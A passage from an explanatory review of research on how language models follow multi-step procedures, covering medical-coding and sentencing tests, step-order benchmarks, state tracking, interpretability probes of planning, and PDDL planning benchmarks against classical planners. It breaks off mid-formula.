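In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on a real procedure, medical coding. Medical coders turn a hospital's discharge summary into a set of standard diagnosis codes by following the ICD-10-CM manual. The 2019 manual consists of 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes.

The rules depend on each other. If a patient with cancer is admitted for chemotherapy, the coder must list the chemotherapy visit first, then decide which other conditions were treated during the stay and which are only part of the patient's history. An entry in the index leads to the list of codes, where another rule may require an additional code or exclude the first one.

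Soni and colleagues also tested models on federal sentencing in the United States. The model reads the facts of a criminal case and calculates the offense level, a number that helps determine the recommended sentence. It has to find the guideline for each crime, apply the adjustments, combine the crimes under another set of rules and then subtract any reductions.

GPT-5 was tested with four ways of accessing the manuals: a single search, repeated searches, browsing tools, and a series of specialised workers that share those tools.

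| Access to the manual | Medical coding: all codes right | Medical coding: share of correct codes found | Sentencing: exact level | Sentencing: average error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1% | 33% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Repeated searches | 1% | 37% | 11% | 2.80 |
| Browsing tools | 1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Specialised workers | 0.7% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

An exact match is a strict standard for medical coding, since the 1,000 cases averaged almost 13 codes each. Someone who got each of 13 codes right 90% of the time would get the whole set right in only about 25% of cases. But GPT-5 found at most 37% of the correct codes, so the strict scoring does not explain its failure.

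The reference answers are also uncertain. The reference codes came from medical coders, who sometimes disagree. For the 200 sentencing cases, the reference was the offense level proposed in a sentencing memorandum, usually the government's. Reviewers checked that the case documents supported that level, but each side writes its memorandum to argue its own case, and the two sides can disagree about which adjustments apply.

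Soni and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts with browsing tools. In 38, the model lost consistency, typically by choosing the wrong entry or guideline early and then continuing sensibly from there. In seven, it stopped too soon, and in five it missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from a single early error more than from small errors adding up.

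The manual contains the whole procedure, but the model has to find the parts that apply to the case, which makes this test harder to compare with the arithmetic one. An error may come from failing to find the right rule, misreading the case or misapplying the rule, and Soni and colleagues do not try to separate these causes.

### Data recipes in a different order

*CDR-Bench* (2026) requires no search and tests whether models follow steps in the order given. In each of its 3,462 tasks, a model must clean up a text, for example by removing web links and then keeping the text only if it has at least 500 characters. The order of the steps can change the result. A text of 520 characters that includes a 60-character link passes if the model checks the length first, but fails if it removes the link first. A program carries out the steps of each task to produce the correct result.

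The main tests used models without tools and with reasoning switched off. The researchers worded each task in three ways and counted it as solved if the model succeeded with at least one wording. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 30.3 | 29.6 | 18.2 |
| Several edits in a fixed order | 22.7 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
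| Several edits where order matters | 14.0 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| The same edits, correct in both orders | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Check before the edits | 62.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| Check between edits | 25.0 | 33.2 | 12.2 |
| Check after the edits | 15.0 | 24.0 | 12.9 |
| Correct with the check in all three positions | 9.5 | 18.7 | 3.7 |

Models score low even on single edits, so much of the difficulty has nothing to do with order. The output must match the reference almost character for character, so a model can fail by leaving in a space that the program removes. When a model must get two or three versions right, failing on any one counts against it.

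The large drop when the check comes later is also partly due to the extra edits required for texts that fail. If a text fails, the correct output is the text as it stood when the check was made. When the check comes first, that is the original text, which the model only has to copy. When the check comes last, the model has to carry out all the edits correctly whether the text passes or not.

The wrong answers give better evidence about order. For recipes whose edits could be done in two orders, the researchers took 1,208 failed outputs from tasks that asked for the less usual order and compared each with the correct results for both orders. Of these outputs, 59.4% were closer to the result of the usual order and 38.6% were closer to that of the requested order. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the split was 68.0% to 29.8%. This is consistent with models sometimes following a default sequence instead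 of the one in the prompt. However, the comparison covers only failures, and an output can resemble one result more than the other for reasons unrelated to order, such as a missed edit.

Reasoning helped most with the checks, where it raised Qwen3.6 35B's score by 19.6 points. The gains were smaller when the order of the edits changed. Results also improved when the model was prompted to list the important intermediate versions of the text and match each step to the version it applied to. The share of cases in which Qwen3.6 35B got all three positions of the check right rose from 3.7% to 12.3%, and GPT-5.4's share rose from 9.5% to 13.5%.

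### Agents that can check their work

These results seem to conflict with the progress of agents on long tasks, since a software project can involve far more than 95 steps. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the software tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of those tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every seven months.

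Both findings can be true because an agent does not have to do every step itself. Panda and colleagues computed their reference answers with a program of a few dozen lines. A model that can write and run such a program only needs to get the program right, and the computer then carries out 95 steps as reliably as five. Lawsen's 15-disk solution works the same way.

An agent can also correct its mistakes, which the compounding formula doesn't account for. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 38% chance of completing 95 steps without a mistake. If a test catches nine out of ten mistakes and the model repairs them before moving on, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes is about 91%. In software, compilers and test programs often do this checking.

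*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used error correction to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, with language models making every move. Without correction, a model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of success. The system gave each step to a separate model call and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. It kept collecting answers for a step until one led the others by a set number of votes.

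A simple calculation shows why voting is effective. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, only one wrong answer is possible, and the votes are independent. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability that the wrong answer wins is about (1/99)ᵏ. The whole solution would then succeed about 34% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. Real mistakes are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a position once may misread it again.

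Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked their model for only a few moves at a time, but it still failed at eight disks. They had no comparable way of catching a wrong move before the next request.

Tools alone are not enough, either. In Soni and colleagues' test, GPT-5 could open any part of the manual, but it got no signal that it had chosen the wrong guideline, so it could reread the rules without discovering the mistake. By contrast, a coding agent that makes a similar mistake may see a test fail within seconds.

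## Keeping track of what each step changes, in answers and inside the model

A model that makes a wrong move halfway through the Tower of Hanoi may have lost track of where the disks are. State-tracking tests check this directly by having the model give each object's location and condition after each step. In the sponge cake recipe, the cream is liquid after step 4 and stiff after step 5. A reader who tracks such changes can tell when the cake is ready for filling without having learned the usual order of steps.

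### From photosynthesis to numbered boxes

*Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to descriptions of real processes. Its dataset, ProPara, contains 488 paragraphs that crowd workers wrote about processes such as photosynthesis and erosion. Annotators turned each paragraph into a grid with a row for each step and a column for each thing that changes. Each cell records whether the thing exists and, if so, where it is. In photosynthesis, water starts in the soil, moves to the roots and then the leaf, and stops existing as water when it combines with light and carbon dioxide.

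The text often leaves these changes unstated. In one paragraph, the ingredients for sugar go into the leaf and no step moves them out, so the reader has to infer that sugar forms there. When asked where sugar is produced, a leading question-answering system of the time replied "glucose".

A current model could answer that question from general knowledge without reading the paragraph. To prevent this, Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, placed random objects in seven numbered boxes and described up to 12 operations that put objects in, took them out or moved them. The model then had to name the contents of a box. Here is a smaller example with three boxes and four moves:

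| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | book, pin | apple | clock |
| 1. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2 | pin | apple, book | clock |
| 2. Move the clock from Box 3 to Box 2 | pin | apple, book, clock | empty |
| 3. Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 3 | pin | book, clock | apple |
| 4. Move the book from Box 2 to Box 1 | book, pin | clock | apple |

Common knowledge doesn't help, because clocks have no usual box. A model that copies the starting description gets Box 1 right but the other two wrong. For Box 2, a model that lists every object the text mentions with the box gives three objects instead of one, and a model that reads only the last sentence about the box misses the clock.

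Kim and Schuster also left out any instruction to empty a box, because it would reveal the answer regardless of the earlier steps. They reported separate scores for boxes that ended up as they began, since a model can get these right by copying the starting description. In a harder version, some instructions moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, so the correct answer depended on what was already inside.

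When asked what a box contained after a series of changes, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting description. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still listed its exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Kim and Schuster linked this ability to training on code, because the GPT-3.5 models had been trained on code and the older models had been trained on little of it.

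Later work suggests that the artificial format accounts for some of the difficulty. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used more natural stories and found that models with fewer than a billion parameters could track entities. People were far from perfect on these stories. Kim and Schuster had not formally tested people on the box task, although they found it easy themselves when they could reread the text.

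### Reading activations and changing them

A model can work out that the clock is in Box 2 in at least two ways. It might update a table of every box's contents after each sentence, or keep no table and look back for the relevant sentences when the question arrives. Both methods can give the right answer, so to tell which one the model uses, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

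A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the location of the clock, from the activations. Its accuracy can be misleading. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas reported that a probe could read the contents of about 75% of the beakers in stories about pouring liquids. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the test cases were trivial, because the beaker still had its original contents or was empty. The probe was right on only 3.1% of the rest.

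An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task requires no planning.

An intervention changes the activations and tests whether the answer follows. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, such as whether the first move takes the book or the pin. They then copy some activations from the first run into the second and measure

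effect = (D patched − D second) / (D first − D second),

where D is how strongly the model prefers the first text's answer to the second's. An effect of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference. An effect of 1 means that they fully restored the first answer, so they carried information that the model uses.

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used an agent's activations during reasoning to predict how settled its next action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular action made the agent switch to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push.

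A failed intervention doesn't prove the information is unused, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss effects that appear when two places change together.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, combined both methods to study how small models follow a sequence of reorderings. They trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. The task is artificial, but in theory many other state-tracking problems can be converted into its five-object version.

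The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one after another, which would take about 100 layers for 100 shuffles if each needed its own layer. A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles (2⁷ = 128).

Li, Guo and Andreas found signs of this pairing method in some models. Others seemed to start with a shortcut based on parity, or whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even. For example, if the order starts as ABC, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. After an even number of swaps, the only possible orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, so parity rules out three of the six orders. These models then used something like the pairing method to choose among the remaining three.

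| Evidence | Pairing models | Parity-first models |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Parity is unreadable, or readable only at the last layer | Parity is readable in early layers |
| Patching | With each layer, the model ignores changes to a much longer opening stretch | Similar, but patching some middle layers gives answers with the wrong parity |
| Longer sequences | Parity and exact order start to fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the exact order |
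| Attention | A tree-like pattern in later layers | Some early components focus on odd shuffles |
| Training | Parity and exact order improve together | The model learns parity first |

In the patching experiment, restoring the activations for the first few shuffles helps in the early layers but not in the later ones, because by then the model has already passed their effects on to later positions. The number of early positions where restoring no longer helps grows exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines shuffles in pairs. If the model updated step by step, this number would grow by one per layer, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of that.

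The same architecture could learn either method. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn pairing, but extra training on parity switched them to the parity-first method. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a more complicated mechanism could produce the same evidence. They also leave open whether models use either method to follow situations in ordinary language.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that a model can learn only the shortcut. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on shuffles of four objects. For long sequences, the models almost always got the parity right but gave the exact order only about 8.3% of the time, or one in 12, as expected from guessing among the 12 orders with the right parity. Rearranging the earlier shuffles barely changed the predictions, although it usually changes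 the correct answer. A model that ignores the order of events can therefore score twice as high as chance, which is one in 24.

### How larger models handle the boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about larger models and ordinary sentences. The team studied the box task in CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and first tested whether the model keeps a table of all the boxes. They trained one set of probes at the last word before the answer to read which box each object was in, and another to read whether each object was in the box the question was about.

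For the objects mentioned in the text, the first set of probes was right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, where chance was about 12%. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. This suggests that the model gathers the information about one box when the question arrives. Probes for the box's earlier contents also found no sign that the model works through the changes one by one in successive layers. The probes were linear, so they could have missed a table stored in a more complicated form.

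Tang and colleagues then looked at how CodeLlama handles the removal of an object. After a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal in the activations at both the word "jar" and the box number. But the jar reappeared in the answer only when the researchers erased this signal at "jar". The model evidently relied on the signal at the object and made little use of the one at the box number. This works in the original task because no two boxes ever hold the same kind of object.

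This led Tang and colleagues to predict that the model would fail on three kinds of text missing from the original task. They wrote 300 examples of each and counted how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
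| An object leaves one box and then goes into another | 62% | 1% |

The first row is the least convincing, because a reader might assume the writer gave the wrong box number. The second row describes a common situation in real procedures. For example, if a cook pours the milk out of one of two bowls, the other bowl still has milk in it.

Erasing the mark also repaired many of the failures. For CodeLlama, it restored the missing object in 66% of the failures of the first kind and 73% of the second, but only 24% of the third, where the model must also get the order of two operations right. The larger model rarely failed on the third kind, so today's strongest models may not have these weaknesses.

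### What an agent acts on

Naming the state correctly and acting on it are different skills. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked agents to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been toggled, without the new setting. It could always work out the setting from the history, which stayed in its prompt.

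Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%. In eight-turn episodes, most of this benefit remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning after every turn, so it did not depend on using earlier reasoning as a memory.

Outdated notes could cause mistakes. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. With these notes in the prompt but no new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times, compared with 10 times without the notes. New reasoning made the agent respond more to the change, but with the notes in the prompt it still moved the file 21 times.

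Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the written reasoning with reasoning for a history in which one lock was different. The agent followed the replacement even where it contradicted the actual history, so it was using the content of the reasoning. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't give the same benefit, and neither did an accurate table of every file's lock and location. A model can therefore be given the correct state and still choose the wrong action. The setting is small and artificial, with four files and two models of eight and nine billion parameters.

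### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns in the activations that correspond to particular concepts) for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit".

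The researchers then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. For the carrot couplet, editing worked only at the line break. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

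Changing the future word changed the line, which is stronger evidence of planning than a probe alone could give. Claude did both parts of such planning that Hanna and Ameisen distinguish. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to prepare a context in which the word fits.

Smaller models planned ahead less. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where writing "an" depends on having already planned the word "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When the larger models wrote couplets, the researchers could switch the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words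 leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so these models mostly planned the rhyme without adjusting the earlier words to fit it.

None of this shows that a model can plan a procedure. A rhyming line needs one final word and a few words that lead naturally to it. In a recipe, each step can change what is possible next, so the cook has to keep track of which preconditions hold. The words before "rabbit" don't create preconditions like these. If one of them is clumsy, the line is awkward but can still rhyme.

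*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to plans with several steps by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. A model that chose its steps only to reach the goal should not favour moves towards the key.

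Probes could decode the model's approximate position, the location of the goal and some of its upcoming moves. After the model reasoned, its activations held more information about its next move and less about later ones. But Arghal and colleagues did not edit these plans to see whether the model's route changed. None of the other experiments changed a model's internal record of a step or subgoal in ordinary instructions to see whether the rest of the procedure changed too.

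## Finding a plan in a formally described world: from PlanBench to the planning competition

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT-3 solved fewer than 7% of a set of small block-stacking problems. In 2026, on a much harder set, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than the programs that had won the latest International Planning Competition. In both tests, the model had to find the actions itself, and a program then ran each plan to see whether it worked.

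### A problem with four blocks

The best-known planning domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. In one example from *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the orange and blue blocks are on the table. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one.

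A state is the set of all facts that are true at a given moment. The effects of an action a fall into two sets, the facts that it makes true, add(a), and the facts that it makes false, del(a). If the action's preconditions hold in state s, the next state is

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In other words, the facts in del(a) drop out and the facts in add(a) come in. Four actions solve the example:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
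|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty | Holding yellow, orange clear | Yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty |
| 2. Put down yellow | Holding yellow | Yellow on table, yellow clear, hand empty | Holding yellow |
| 3. Pick up orange | Orange on table, orange clear, hand empty | Holding orange | Orange on table, orange clear, hand empty |
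| 4. Stack orange on red | Holding orange, red clear | Orange on red, orange clear, hand empty | Holding orange, red clear |

A validator checks the table row by row. If a plan began with step 3, the validator would reject it at once because the yellow block would still be on the orange one. If a plan stopped after step 3, every action would be legal, but the orange block would be in the hand and the goal would not be met.

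GPT-4 gave a six-action plan. After putting down the yellow block, it unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table. The plan is still valid because the goal doesn't specify what is under the red block.

### Hiding what the words mean

Language models are trained on a lot of text about blocks, hands and stacking, so a model might write "unstack" before "pick up" because that order is common in text, without checking any preconditions. To test for this, Valmeekam and colleagues obfuscated their problems by replacing the names with misleading words or random strings, so that "unstack yellow orange" might become "k7x q2 m9".

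The disguised problem is exactly as hard as the original for a classical planner, a program that searches for plans by following the formal rules. A model that solves both versions didn't need the original words, though it may still have recognised a familiar problem from its structure.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) disguised 40 Blocksworld problems in stages by replacing the names used in them. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without special training in reasoning, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions did not hold. Actions with unmet preconditions suggest that the model lost track of the state or the rules, but a malformed action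 may only be a mistake in copying an unfamiliar name.

### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

The main PlanBench test has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a shortest plan of 2 to 16 actions. Given one solved example, InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%.

InstructGPT-3 did far better on another part of the benchmark. Valmeekam and colleagues showed it a problem and its solution, then gave it the same problem with the goal's facts in a different order. It solved 77.8% of the reordered problems, slightly more than GPT-4. A model can score well on this test without planning, by copying the plan from the example.

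The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University concluded that language models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", meaning that they assemble something similar to what they have read. The evidence is in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), where the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the same problems misleading names, no ordinary model reached 5%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. A model that could combine translating with planning should have come close to its score on the original problems.

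The group still recommended using language models for planning, with the model proposing plans and a separate program rejecting the invalid ones. This arrangement had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

In their 2024 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview, which had come out a week earlier. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. Because the Mystery names had been public for two years, they also made a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of it. They also changed the prompt format, so the new names may not account for the whole drop.

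o1-preview did much worse on larger problems. With 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6% of 110 problems, even with the ordinary names. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete but useless plan for 54.

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and a new kind of system, a large reasoning model. By this classification, its success does not contradict the claim that ordinary language models cannot plan. Their disagreement with later researchers is therefore partly about whether reasoning models count as language models. If they do, as in most of the research described so far, the claim was already doubtful in 2024. But o1-preview was still far from reliable, and *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), which compared nine models with a classical planner in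 five domains, found no model that planned robustly.

### Language models against the competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) sets a much harder test. The May 2026 version tests seven models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, so the models could not have seen these tasks before. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in the main PlanBench test.

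Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A standard validation program, VAL, checked every plan. The classical planners each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition track for finding good plans within a time limit, solved 234. DecStar, which won the speed track, solved 227, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204.

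| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
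| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

The progress across OpenAI's models is clearer than the narrow win over the planners. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random strings, and GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably comes from GPT-5's training in reasoning. If so, the results support part of the older argument, since GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, failed when the names were meaningless.

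Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends heavily on the choice of domains. It solved 21 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and 15 more in Spanner, but 15 fewer in Rovers, nine fewer in Miconic and seven fewer in Sokoban. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini. The two approaches are about equally strong on this collection overall, but do well in different domains.

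Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, it is enough to pick up the spanners along the way and use them at the gate. Spanner is difficult for many classical planners because they ignore what actions use up when they estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Each spanner works only once and the path runs one way, so these planners can reach the gate with too few spanners.

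Sokoban has no comparable routine. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so an early push can make the goal unreachable, and the player has to plan ahead on each map. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than a third of the Sokoban tasks.

Repetition does not explain all the results, though. A lift can always carry passengers one at a time, yet Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 Miconic tasks, while all three planners solved every one. The length of the plans may be the problem. The largest tasks had 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions.

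Still, some of the models' plans were very long. GPT-5, for example, wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions. To have an even chance of writing that many actions without a mistake, a model can average at most about one mistake per 2,500 actions. One plan doesn't establish that GPT-5's error rate is that low, but the plan is hard to reconcile with a general limit of a few dozen moves.

### Did Gemini recognise the disguised tasks?

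Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by only 14, compared with 53 for GPT-5. In its reasoning for four of the eight domains, Gemini often identified the domain despite the random names. For example, it inferred from rules about pushing boxes around a grid that the domain was Sokoban. It could then have used what it had learned about Sokoban in training, which may explain why obfuscation affected it less.

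Corrêa and colleagues found cases where Gemini recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but none where it recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition explained the high score, Gemini should have lost far more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

| | Ordinary names | Random strings | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recognised domains | 104 | 97 | −7 |
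| Four unrecognised domains | 141 | 134 | −7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group, which is good evidence that it did not solve the disguised tasks mainly by identifying them. The comparison is imperfect because the domains differ in difficulty and a model can use a familiar method without naming the domain. Scores also vary from run to run. In Transport, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. These gains may come from chance or from additional reasoning, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least, wrote much longer reasoning when the names were meaningless.

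All eight domains are also well known among planning researchers, and papers and programs about them are on the open web. A new domain with unfamiliar rules would be a stronger test, because a model could not have learned a method for it.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks that the goal required. This method falls between a script and a plan as the first section described them. It is ready-made and works for any Blocksworld task, but the model still has to use the goal to decide where each block goes and track the state correctly over hundreds of actions. A memorised sequence of actions would not solve a new task with hundreds of blocks.

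### What a plan costs

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved. The language models need clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of these chips' memory. The experiment limited time and memory only for the planners, so the comparison does not show which approach would solve more tasks with the same resources.

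Even on the small PlanBench problems, o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem in 2024 and cost $42 per hundred, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Fast Downward also guarantees that its plans are correct, whereas a model's plan needs checking. If a task is already written in PDDL, there is usually little reason to prefer the model. But the model can also work from a description in ordinary language, which a classical planner cannot use.

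### Why other tests give lower scores

Three other studies are much less favourable to language models. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate skills that a classical planner combines. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple version of Sokoban. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board until they are in order.

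| Study | Strongest models tested | Task | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | Write a plan for a PDDL task | Any valid plan |
| Kokel and colleagues | o1-preview, GPT OSS 120B | Answer eight kinds of question about actions and states | A fully correct answer, with no partial credit |
| Monti and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 | Push one box along a corridor | The exact sequence of moves |
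| Schepanowski and Ling | GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solve an 8-puzzle | A legal solution that never returns to an earlier board |

Older models and strict scoring explain most of the disagreement with ACPBench Hard. SokoBench differs mainly because its task measures counting more than planning. The 8-puzzle result is harder to dismiss because that study and the competition test both used GPT-5.

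#### Questions about single actions

ACPBench Hard has 1,040 questions from 13 domains. In the four-block example, one question would be which actions are possible at the start, and the complete answer is unstacking the yellow block or the red one. Another would require naming a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every plan. One landmark is that the orange block is clear, because the hand cannot pick it up otherwise.

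o1-preview did best at predicting what an action changes (89%) and choosing an action that brings the goal closer (80%). It listed all the possible actions correctly only 44% of the time. It was right 12% of the time when asked for an action that can never become possible.

The scoring makes some of these figures look worse than they are. A list of possible actions scores zero if it omits one. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%. It found the first faulty action in a plan only 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position, so about 90% of its answers were right or one position away.

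Most models could also write no more than 1,000 tokens, including their reasoning, though the two GPT OSS models were allowed 4,000. A limit of 1,000 is very low for a reasoning model. In the competition test, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens on a single task. The low limit may explain why DeepSeek R1 got only 5% of the lists right, while DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length, got 21%.

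The abstract of Kokel and colleagues' 2026 version still concludes that "current frontier language models" have a long way to go. The strongest model in the paper dates from September 2024, so the conclusion does not apply to 2026 models. A low score on one of the component questions also does not prove that a model cannot plan. A classical planner needs the full list of possible actions because it searches through them, but judging by the 80%, a model can choose a useful action without listing the rest.

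A newer analysis of the same questions gives some reason for caution. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared statistical models of the answers and found that two separate abilities explained the results better than one. In their preferred version, the probability of a correct answer is

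p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

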